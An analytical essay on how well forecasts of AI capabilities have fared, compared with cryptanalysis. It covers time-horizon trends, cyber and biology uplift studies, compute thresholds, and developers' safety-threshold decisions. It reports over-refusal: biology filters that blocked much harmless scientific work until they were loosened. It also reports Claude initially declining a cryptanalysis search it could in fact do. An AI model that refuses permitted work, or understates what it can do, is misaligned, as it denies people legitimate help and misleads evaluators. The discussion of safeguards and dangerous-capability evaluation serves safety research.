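Extrapolating from o3's 110 minutes at the original 207-day doubling time gives a horizon of about 13 hours on 20 November 2026. The reported horizon was one work week, which is roughly three times as long if a work week is 40 hours. At the original rate, the horizon would not have reached 40 hours until October 2027, so the forecast was at least 11 months too late. Starting from o3 makes the forecast look more accurate than it was, because o3 was already above the trend line.

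At one doubling every 3.6 months, a 40-hour horizon in November 2026 would grow to 167 hours by mid-2027, a year before the earliest date in Kwa and colleagues' range. A developer who had planned safeguards around the 2025 trend would then have them ready too late. Brent's errors after 2009 were less dangerous because they encouraged people to replace their keys earlier than necessary.

A forecaster in January 2026 could choose among the three doubling times in the revised data. The table starts from the 320-minute horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025.

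| Doubling time | Predicted horizon, 20 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| 196 days (models since 2019) | 19 hours |
| 131 days (models since 2023) | 36 hours |
| 89 days (models since 2024) | 89 hours |
| Reported | About 40 hours |

The middle choice came closest, but I would not read much into that. The reported value comes from a different set of tasks, and GPT-6 Astra came out before the update, so counting time only up to its release would favour a somewhat faster trend. The range of predictions is more informative. Starting the same data at three different years gave forecasts that differed more than fourfold within a year.

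Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, made almost exactly this choice in public. On 14 January she predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she raised her figure in case progress had sped up. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she considered the forecast much too conservative. The November result is near the top of her range, so her forecast was too low but not badly calibrated.

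Earlier analyses had shown signs of the faster pace. In August 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt calculated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time had been about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by the research group Epoch AI, dates a 40% acceleration in METR's series to October 2024. Epoch AI links it to the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and to heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

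The pace could change again because AI now contributes to AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a METR study which found that Anthropic's capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (confidence interval 1.3 to 3 times). METR thought AI's own research work probably caused most of the increase. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). If the finding is right, a straight line through past data will keep giving dates that are too late.

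### Forecasts of benchmark scores

Forecasts of scores on a fixed benchmark have sometimes erred in the other direction. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (February 2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues tested six forecasting methods on past results from 38 language models. They then used a model's release date to predict its Elo rating, which comes from people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers, and used that rating to predict its benchmark score.

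One of the benchmarks was SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix real bugs in open-source software. Pimpale and colleagues predicted that the best agents would score 87% by the beginning of 2026. The best score a major developer had announced by then was 80.9%, for Claude Opus 4.5, so the forecast was about six points too high. They had warned that their forecast might be too low, because their method ignored the gains from letting models compute for longer before answering. They also predicted 54% for agents not specially tuned for the task, but the accuracy of that forecast depends on how much tuning is allowed.

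*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published in April 2025, was further off. It required a score of 85% on the same benchmark by the end of August 2025, but the best score by then was about 75%, as a commenter pointed out on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The best score rose only six more points by the end of the year.

In 2025, forecasters overestimated progress on one measure of programming ability and underestimated it on another. Part of the reason is that the first measure is a percentage, which can't rise above 100, while the second is a time horizon, which has no upper limit. Errors in a test's questions can lower the ceiling further. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a general-knowledge test on which about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that scores much above 93% must be cheating. A forecaster who extends a trend past that ceiling will predict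 scores that no model can honestly reach, even if models are improving as fast as expected.

### Hacking ability

The trend most relevant to dangerous capabilities is in cyberattacks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking skills since 2023, using puzzles and simulated networks that require multi-step attacks. In November 2025 it estimated that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reported that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" even the faster trend.

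Doubling every eight months multiplies the measure by 2.8 over a year, and doubling every 4.7 months multiplies it by 5.9. A defender who planned with November's eight-month estimate would have expected about half as much progress in the coming year as one who waited for February's 4.7-month estimate. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model "a step up" in a field already moving rapidly.

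Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and drew a straight line through the scores since early 2025. The version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026 was about seven months ahead of the line, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. Someone who followed the trend would have expected a model like it around November. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the line.

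Mythos's advantage over GPT-5.5 became visible only on newer tests such as ExploitGym, in which models try to turn 898 known vulnerabilities into working attacks. Several early comparisons had used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos, so some sceptics were partly right to argue that it was no better than GPT-5.5. Other comparisons used benchmarks that both models had nearly saturated, where the difference hardly showed.

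Nearly all of these benchmarks measure exploitation, the use of a flaw that is already known, but an attacker also has to find flaws. Epoch AI had no unsaturated benchmark for finding them, so it relied on indirect evidence. Reports of serious flaws from 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, after Anthropic let companies use Mythos to check their own software. But Anthropic also offered up to $100 million in free use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. When Mythos checked curl, which is heavily audited networking software, it found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

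Seven months is a small surprise compared with those in cryptanalysis, where the HAWK attack saved as much work as 63 years of hardware progress. Combining many tests in an index probably smooths out sudden jumps, so a ready-made attack on one kind of system could still arrive without warning in the index. Seven months still matters to defenders, because it may be most of the time they have to patch their software before other developers release equally capable models.

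### Thresholds in training operations

A regulator can estimate a model's capability from the amount of computation used to train it instead of extrapolating test results, much as cryptanalysts estimate the work an attack requires from its steps. Training computation is usually measured in arithmetic operations. For a typical language model, the number of operations is about six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the training text. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.8 × 10^25 operations.

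The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, so its developer must evaluate it and reduce the risks. The example would exceed that threshold but fall below the 10^26 operations in California's 2025 law on frontier models and in the reporting rule that President Biden introduced in 2023 and President Trump revoked in 2025. Some companies chose a relative trigger. Anthropic's 2023 safety policy called for new tests whenever "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as extra operations, had grown fourfold.

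These thresholds are attractive because a developer knows before a training run starts roughly how many operations it will take, whereas no one can test the finished model until it exists.

Better algorithms steadily reduce the number of operations needed for a given capability. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) put results from many benchmarks on a single scale, then estimated how much of the improvement in leading models came from extra computing and how much from better software. It concluded that the computing needed to reach the same capability falls about sixfold each year. The split is hard to estimate because leading models usually gained both at once. If the figure is right, a threshold set at a fixed number of operations will soon miss models as capable as those it was meant to cover.

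| Years after the rule is written | Operations for the same capability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

After about 15 months, a developer could train a model as capable as the original with fewer than 10^25 operations. By contrast, the RSA-240 team credited better factoring software with a three- to fourfold speed-up over a decade. Key lengths could stay fixed for years partly because attacks improved so slowly.

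In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had each used less than 10^26 operations, and in many cases far less. The Chinese outlet 机器之心 reported his statement in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) ("Anthropic publishes its loss curves in a rare move, revealing three generations of powerful internal models"). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) called the low figures bad news for proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters, because dangerous models might soon be trainable on clusters too small to monitor. A commenter replied that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have exceeded 10^26.

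"Less than 10^26" could also mean 5 × 10^25, and the EU's lower threshold would still cover that model. Regulators could keep lowering the threshold to match algorithmic progress, but if they cut it sixfold each year, they would soon be regulating models that a university department could afford to train, most of which would be harmless.

### Training loss as an alternative

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies pace themselves partly by pretraining loss. Before a model learns to follow instructions, its developers train it to predict the next token in a large body of text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. Researchers often express the loss as perplexity, where a perplexity of four means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Better algorithms can lower the loss, so it reflects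 progress that a count of training operations leaves out.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief scientist, responded for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but said it doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) ("METR proposes an explanation for the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and the capability measures") reports his explanation that this second stage has produced large capability gains with almost no change in loss.

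Loss and test scores already show different trends for 2026. According to Techkoll, METR found that the loss of OpenAI's models had fallen four to ten times faster since the start of the year than from 2022 to 2025. Neither Epoch AI's capability index nor METR's own showed a similar change in trend. Three METR researchers hypothesized that models also differ in how well they use a long answer to work through a problem, which would allow test scores to rise while loss stays flat, or loss to fall while test scores stay flat. Until someone confirms this, forecasts that extrapolate loss can differ widely from those that extrapolate test scores, even for the same models.

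### Whether the measured task is the dangerous one

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, while real work often has neither. In METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations for METR staff to judge. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful, although newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a similar test using Epoch AI's own office work. None of the six models tested, including the two that led Epoch AI's index, met the standard expected of an employee.

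Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the 80% horizons implied by benchmark trends with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about AI's performance on their own internal work. The benchmark figures were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. Familiarity with the work can explain some, but not all, of this gap. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took five to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's code as its maintainers did, and METR's task lengths are closer to a contractor's time than a maintainer's. A task that takes a newcomer 40 hours might therefore take an insider two to eight.

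How much such gaps shift the trend's dates depends on how fast the horizon is growing, though critics sometimes conclude from the gaps that the dates are worthless. If a dangerous skill has a horizon a tenth as long as the measured skill's and improves at the same pace, it is 3.3 doublings behind, or about a year at 3.6 months per doubling. A hundredfold gap would be two years. At the original paper's pace of 207 days per doubling, the same gaps would be nearly two and nearly four years.

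The calculation assumes that the dangerous skill improves at the same pace. METR has found similar exponential growth in several other fields, though at very different levels, which gives the assumption some support. The assumption would fail for a skill that reinforcement learning barely helps because success is slow or expensive to check. Growing a pathogen in a laboratory could be one such skill. An amateur's progress there depends on practical skill as well as advice, and METR's software tasks measure neither.

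## Expert forecasts of AI, and the thresholds developers set

Many dangerous skills, such as growing a pathogen, have no series of past results to extrapolate. Forecasters can instead ask people for their judgement, as the Global Risk Institute does for quantum computers. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict, has done this for AI since 2022. It usually questions both specialists and "superforecasters", people who predicted world events unusually accurately in earlier tournaments.

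### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 specialists and superforecasters to see whether people who disagreed about threats to humanity could change each other's minds. Its 172 questions covered subjects including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the outcomes for the 38 questions whose answers are now known.

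Four of them asked how well AI would do on tests. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

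In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Both groups had underestimated progress on all four tests, and the superforecasters were further off.

The four outcomes are probably only weak evidence that specialists judge AI better than superforecasters do. The specialists gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters gave it. If the outcomes were independent, the combined result would be about 65 times as likely under the specialists' forecasts. But the same general improvement in language models raised all four results, so together they are probably only slightly stronger evidence than one would be.

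Across all 38 questions, however, the specialists were only about as accurate as the other group. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still did not beat the extended trend. FRI points out that many of the questions suited simple rules because they concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. The result is therefore weak evidence about how to forecast a sudden new capability.

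Forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median specialist predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The median superforecaster also expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the median specialist expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. One plausible reason for the contrast with AI is that somebody has to finance and build a carbon-capture plant, while a test score can jump on the day a company releases a new model.

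FRI found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the short-term questions and their beliefs about catastrophe by 2100, so these results would give a government little help in deciding whose warnings to believe.

### The expert panel

Since the summer of 2025, FRI has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys its members in waves. For LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered questions about AI in science between 18 August and 15 September 2025. The experts included computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people working in industry.

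*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are famous mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. One of them, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved with AI assistance in November 2026.

The timing suggests that the experts expected slower progress, although a 60% forecast that comes true is not an error. Spreading the 60% evenly over the years to 2040 would give a chance of about 5% by November 2026. The experts probably put it lower, since anyone who expects AI to keep improving would give more weight to the later years.

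Murphy and colleagues also found that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings that superintelligence was imminent. About half of the variation in the forecasts, which a median does not show, came from wide disagreement among the experts, and the other half came from each expert's own uncertainty.

The panel is too new to show whether its probabilities are well calibrated. It did not repeat an earlier question until its eighth wave, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). That wave also included near-term forecasts of METR's time horizon, which should be possible to score much sooner than forecasts for 2040.

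### A virology test that AI had already passed

Forecasters can also be wrong about what AI can do today. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The survey asked them how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose, and how that likelihood would change if language models gained various abilities.

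The median specialist put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached certain levels of performance. One of these was matching a top team of virologists at working out what had gone wrong in laboratory experiments. Participants expected this to take years, but researchers ran the test and found that AI had already done it.

FRI's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that 78% of the specialists had doctorates and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. But someone can know virology without knowing how well the latest model does on a virology test. FRI could have avoided this error by running the test first and giving participants the result.

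SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety had published the test, called the Virology Capabilities Test, in the same year. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that virologists with internet access scored an average of 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the virologists on the same questions.

According to the median specialist's estimate, that result should have made a large epidemic five times as likely. A later FRI survey of 77 different people suggests that forecasters did not raise their estimates to match. Their median estimate for a human-caused outbreak in 2028 was also 0.3%, even though the new question was slightly broader and counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. Some may not have known about the test result. Others may have doubted that a high score would help anyone in a laboratory, and a trial already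 under way would soon give them a reason for that doubt.

### What happened in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helped novices in a real laboratory. The 153 participants had almost no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Over eight weeks, they spent 39 four-hour sessions on tasks resembling the steps needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus commonly used in research.

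The researchers randomly assigned 76 novices to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They turned off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The models included o3, which had outscored the virologists.

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the forecasts of 77 people surveyed by FRI with the results of a wet lab study. Only four people with AI and five without it completed all three core tasks. Both the survey respondents and the study's researchers had expected far more people in each group to succeed.

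| Median forecast of the share who would succeed | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity specialists | 12% | 27% |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The overall median forecast implied that about 21 people with AI would succeed. The virologists were the furthest off, possibly because experts forget how hard their work is for a beginner, although a sample of 17 is too small to be sure. The superforecasters came closest, the reverse of what happened with the AI tests in 2022.

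The trial is much less conclusive about how much AI helped. So few people finished that, by the researchers' calculation, it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all five tasks, they estimated that AI made people about 1.3 times as likely to complete the core tasks, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.35. The superforecasters' medians imply a doubling, which is within that range. The virologists' medians imply an increase of a third, almost exactly the pooled estimate, even though their forecasts for each group were the least accurate.

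The group with AI did make more partial progress. A larger share of them reached each of 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, and they finished that task about six days sooner. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for the assembly task. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful source.

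These details help explain why o3 could outscore virologists on a test yet help novices so little. An expert writes each test question and includes the information needed to answer it. In the laboratory, a novice has to notice that something is wrong, describe it to the model, recognise a bad answer and carry out a good one by hand. The test measures only part of this process. A high score is a good reason to investigate further, but it does not show that an amateur could make a weapon.

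The trial also does not prove safety. The organisers supplied the laboratory and the materials and split the work into separate tasks, which made the trial easier than a real attempt. But they gave participants only four hours of training in using AI and eight weeks to succeed, and a determined group could take longer. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

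The trial is also weak evidence about the models of late 2026, which are more than a year newer. Better models, or models connected to specialised biology software, could soon stop getting DNA sequences wrong, but poor manual skills are harder to fix with software. After seeing the results, the median forecaster in FRI's survey expected 7% of people with AI to succeed in a 2026 repeat of the trial and 11% in 2030. The forecasters had just learned that they had overestimated AI, so they may have corrected too far by predicting such small increases.

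Most of the forecasters did not change their minds much about the risk of an outbreak. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said they would raise it to 0.7% if a new trial found that 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without, so repeating the trial with current models could change their views considerably.

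### How developers define a threshold

AI developers have to decide when to add safeguards while these questions are still unsettled. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known type of weapon with catastrophic potential.

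The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model crosses this threshold if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred people in the world with the necessary expertise. The baseline is what the team could have done with the best AI models of 2023, so other developers' progress since then does not make the threshold harder to cross.

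Testing these definitions directly would mean helping people build a weapon, so Anthropic's staff have to combine test scores, exercises with volunteers and expert opinion instead. The policy says the company cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. The company's chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate.

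Only one of the company's thresholds explicitly allows for a forecast. It covers AI that speeds up AI research, and one way to cross it is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" progress at twice the normal rate, probably because of automation. In the policy's example, more computing and better algorithms normally increase a model's effective training ninefold in a year. At twice that rate, two years of progress would fit into one, and the increase would be 81-fold.

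That threshold is already in dispute. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 stated that the company's measurements did not show a sustained twofold acceleration due to AI, and that external testing was consistent with this. But METR (2026), which tested the model for ten working days, said it was not trying to verify compliance with any of the company's thresholds. METR later estimated a roughly twofold acceleration. The company nevertheless decided in November that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold.

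In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objected strongly to that decision. METR's estimate is too uncertain to show whether progress has passed the twofold mark, so the word "expect" matters a lot. If the acceleration is already close to twofold and AI's share of the research is growing, it is hard to see why the company would not expect to pass that mark soon.

Anthropic's policy does not require it to warn the public before a model crosses a threshold. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months. If it decides that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier models, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, earlier versions of the policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching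 the next capability level. Anthropic dropped this unilateral promise in February 2026, arguing that a pause by one company could let less careful competitors set the pace of AI development.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar frameworks. OpenAI's, revised in April 2025, has a "High" level for models that could make existing routes to severe harm easier and a "Critical" level for models that could open new ones. It requires safeguards before OpenAI releases a High model and while it develops a Critical one. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework comes closest to the safety margins used in cryptography, because it sets an alert level on its tests below the dangerous capability, to warn that a model might reach that capability before the next round of testing.

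### The biology threshold in practice

Anthropic first applied its stricter biology safeguards in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) explains that the company could not rule out that the model would give significant help with weapons. Applying the safeguards without waiting for proof created a safety margin.

The laboratory trial began a month later and gave its participants access to Opus 4. The participants were also close to the people the lower threshold describes, since most were undergraduates and half were studying or had studied biological sciences. The trial found no significant benefit, so the company probably acted before the danger was real. But the trial was too small to exclude a substantial benefit, so acting then may not have been an error, and if it was, it was an error in the safer direction.

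CB-2 has been harder to judge. The table shows the company's decisions on its strongest models since June 2026.

| Model | Date | Decision on CB-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | June | Not crossed, but much less clear than for earlier models |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | Not crossed, with some uncertainty |
| Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Not crossed |
| Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | Not crossed |

The threshold changed just before the first of these decisions. Until May, it covered models that could give significant help to moderately resourced teams with expert support. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that Anthropic then changed the test to whether a model could replace a world-leading specialist, and called the change a clarification. The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the new test as an "updated threshold".

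The wording matters because Anthropic also concluded in June that Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic would have found it harder to say that such a model fell short of the old definition. The new definition may well describe the danger better, but anyone who predicted at the start of 2026 when a model would reach CB-2 can no longer score that forecast unambiguously.

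Anthropic based its decision on Opus 5.5 partly on its earlier decision about Mythos 5.1. It found that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in biology and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept the earlier model below the threshold. This shortcut is reasonable when two models are similar, but any mistake about the first model carries over to the second.

For Mythos 5.2, the company asked specialists to complete difficult research plans within 16 hours with the model's help. One scenario involved viruses that infect bacteria and the other rare earths, presumably as harmless substitutes for weapons work. In the system card passages that Mowshowitz quotes, 27 of the 32 participants said the task would have been impossible in that time without the model. Graders estimated that the work done with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days without a model, and the work done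 with Opus 5.5 would have taken 8.4.

By that measure, the model's usefulness had nearly doubled in seven weeks. But no plan scored more than three out of ten for feasibility. The model was very good at reviewing research and analysing data, but it was often wrong about which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed CB-2, and Mowshowitz agreed.

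Mowshowitz doubted, however, that this way of testing would give advance warning of a sudden jump in capability. Each model does a little better than the last, and the company then decides whether the total is too high, without having set a limit in advance. A forecaster therefore has no fixed level to extrapolate towards. The models already have much of the necessary knowledge, so the feasibility scores could also stay low for several more releases and then rise abruptly once someone finds a way to correct the models' poor judgement.

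Testing every model before release would protect the public even if Anthropic could not predict the jump, as long as the tests detected the change. But it would not give the company time to build new safeguards, and a thief could steal the model before its release. The tests are also slow to adapt. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* found that most of the company's case depended on exercises with human participants, which take a lot of work to run. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of dated from May.

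Anthropic's safeguards partly make up for the lack of warning. Opus 5.5 and the public versions of Mythos, called Fable, already have wider biology filters than CB-1 alone requires, similar to those the policy prescribes for a model that crosses CB-2. If Anthropic has misjudged the threshold by one or two releases, ordinary users would still face most of the intended restrictions. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), approved biomedical organisations can apply for Mythos itself, which has fewer restrictions.

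This margin hinders legitimate researchers. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut the number of blocked biology requests by about 85%, because the filters were stopping too much harmless work. It kept the restrictions on virology and toxicology.

A month later, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could help develop biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. The trial did not measure how much a model helps trained scientists. They have the practical skills that the novices in the trial lacked, so a model that supplies only knowledge could help them more.

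## Which methods carry over from cryptanalysis to AI

People used the history of factoring to think about AI long before AI agents set factoring records. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) measured how fast algorithms had improved in six fields, including factoring, to judge how they might improve once there is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most mental work. The gains were mostly incremental and fairly smooth. AI Impacts (2017), a research project on AI forecasting, calculated that the factoring record had grown by about 4.5 digits a year over roughly half a century.

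From RSA-768 in 2009 to RSA-896 in 2026, however, the record grew by only 2.3 digits a year, about half the earlier rate. If a smooth trend can slow that much within its own field, its shape is weak evidence about another field. It is more useful to ask which features of cryptanalysis made its forecasts succeed or fail, and whether AI shares them.

### How the two problems compare

| Feature | Cryptanalysis | AI | How AI forecasters are placed |
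|---|---|---|---|
| Precise target | Factor this number | "Significantly help" a person with basic training | Worse |
| Answer anyone can check | Multiply the factors | Trials and expert judgement, except in fields such as hacking | Worse |
| Known scaling formula | Running time of the number field sieve | Computing predicts training loss, not particular skills | Worse |
| Separable hardware and algorithmic progress | Teams can run old and new software on the same machine | Estimates of yearly algorithmic gains run from threefold to sixfold | Worse |
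| Hidden capability | A state can keep an attack secret for decades | Companies tend to release within months, but tests can miss abilities | Slightly better |
| Time defenders need | 10 to 20 years | Months for filters, years for other defences | Similar for filters, worse for the rest |
| Effect of the forecast on the outcome | Changes how hard people try, not the mathematics | Can hasten or delay the capability itself | Worse for scoring, better for acting |

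A forecaster can make an AI target precise by naming a test result, such as a quarter of novices completing three laboratory tasks with a model's help. The forecast is then easy to score, but someone still has to argue that a model that reaches this result is dangerous. That argument is trivial for RSA, because anyone who factors the key has broken the encryption.

Checking results is easier in cryptanalysis than in AI, but by less than the factoring records suggest. Matthew Green wrote in Cryptography Engineering that models are much better at producing convincing but misleading results than real ones. Running the HAWK attack showed within hours whether it worked, but Anthropic's researchers spent several hundred hours learning enough cryptography to check the AES attack and write it up. Checking an exploit is like checking the HAWK attack, since the exploit either gives the attacker control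 of the machine or doesn't, but checking results in biology is unlike either case.

The lack of a formula for how dangerous AI capabilities scale matters most for long-range forecasts. In cryptanalysis, the running-time formula for the number field sieve predicted the relative difficulty of RSA-260 and RSA-896 fairly closely. Nobody has a comparable formula for calculating, from a model's training budget, the chance that it could guide a novice through a virology protocol.

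Separating hardware from algorithms is also harder in AI. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from February 2026, collects three estimates of how quickly the computing needed for a fixed level of performance halves. They range from six to eight months, or roughly a three- to fourfold gain each year, while Epoch AI's comparison of many benchmarks gave sixfold. Over three years, a threefold annual gain compounds to 27 and a sixfold one to 216. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls "algorithmic progress" a bit of a misnomer because the gains also come from better data. Without separating hardware gains from the rest, a forecaster can't predict how a chip shortage would affect the trend.

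AI companies have a commercial reason to release their work, so they probably keep fewer long-term secrets than intelligence agencies do. But a few weeks of secrecy can leave outsiders unsure what a company has achieved. According to 科技日报's *AI破解重要加密算法传闻搅动密码学界* (2026) ("Rumours that AI has cracked important encryption algorithms stir the cryptography world"), Scott Aaronson wrote on 27 November that an AI company would soon publish a major theoretical advance in cryptanalysis that threatened no existing system. Anthropic's lattice algorithm appeared three days later and matched that description.

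There were also rumours that week that a company had broken RSA-2048. On 30 November Germany's federal cybersecurity agency announced that its experts were "intensively reviewing" the claim (Tangermann, 2026, *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab*). A national agency with its own cryptographers could not dismiss the rumour from public evidence. Aaronson, who had helped start the speculation, wrote the same day that he had only untraceable rumours of any immediate threat but couldn't rule them out completely.

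A company can also miss an ability in its own model. In the first AES runs, Claude declined to look for a better attack and wrote that there was nothing easy to find in such a well-studied cipher. A researcher replied that models tend to think the problem is impossible and need a good amount of prompting. Claude then rebuilt its setup to search for new ideas, and the improved attack followed within about a week. A tester who stopped after the first runs would have wrongly recorded that the model lacked the ability, a kind of error that doesn't arise in factoring.

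Defenders of AI systems need less time than cryptographers, but the threat also grows faster. The work behind the factoring record grew about sixfold, or 2.6 doublings, in the decade after RSA-768, and a decade is quick for a cryptographic migration. If an AI ability doubles every four months, it doubles 2.25 times while defenders spend nine months building a filter. The units differ, so the comparison is loose, but by this measure the threat grows no more while the filter is built than it does during a quick migration. If a defence takes three years, such as stockpiling protective equipment, the ability would double nine times before it was ready.

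Finally, a forecast that AI will soon be able to do something dangerous may persuade a developer to wait or investors to fund faster development, whereas a forecast about RSA can't change how hard factoring is. If safeguards arrive in time and no disaster follows, the AI forecast may look like a false alarm. Forecasters can reduce this problem by predicting when the ability will exist rather than when someone will misuse it.

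### The methods in turn

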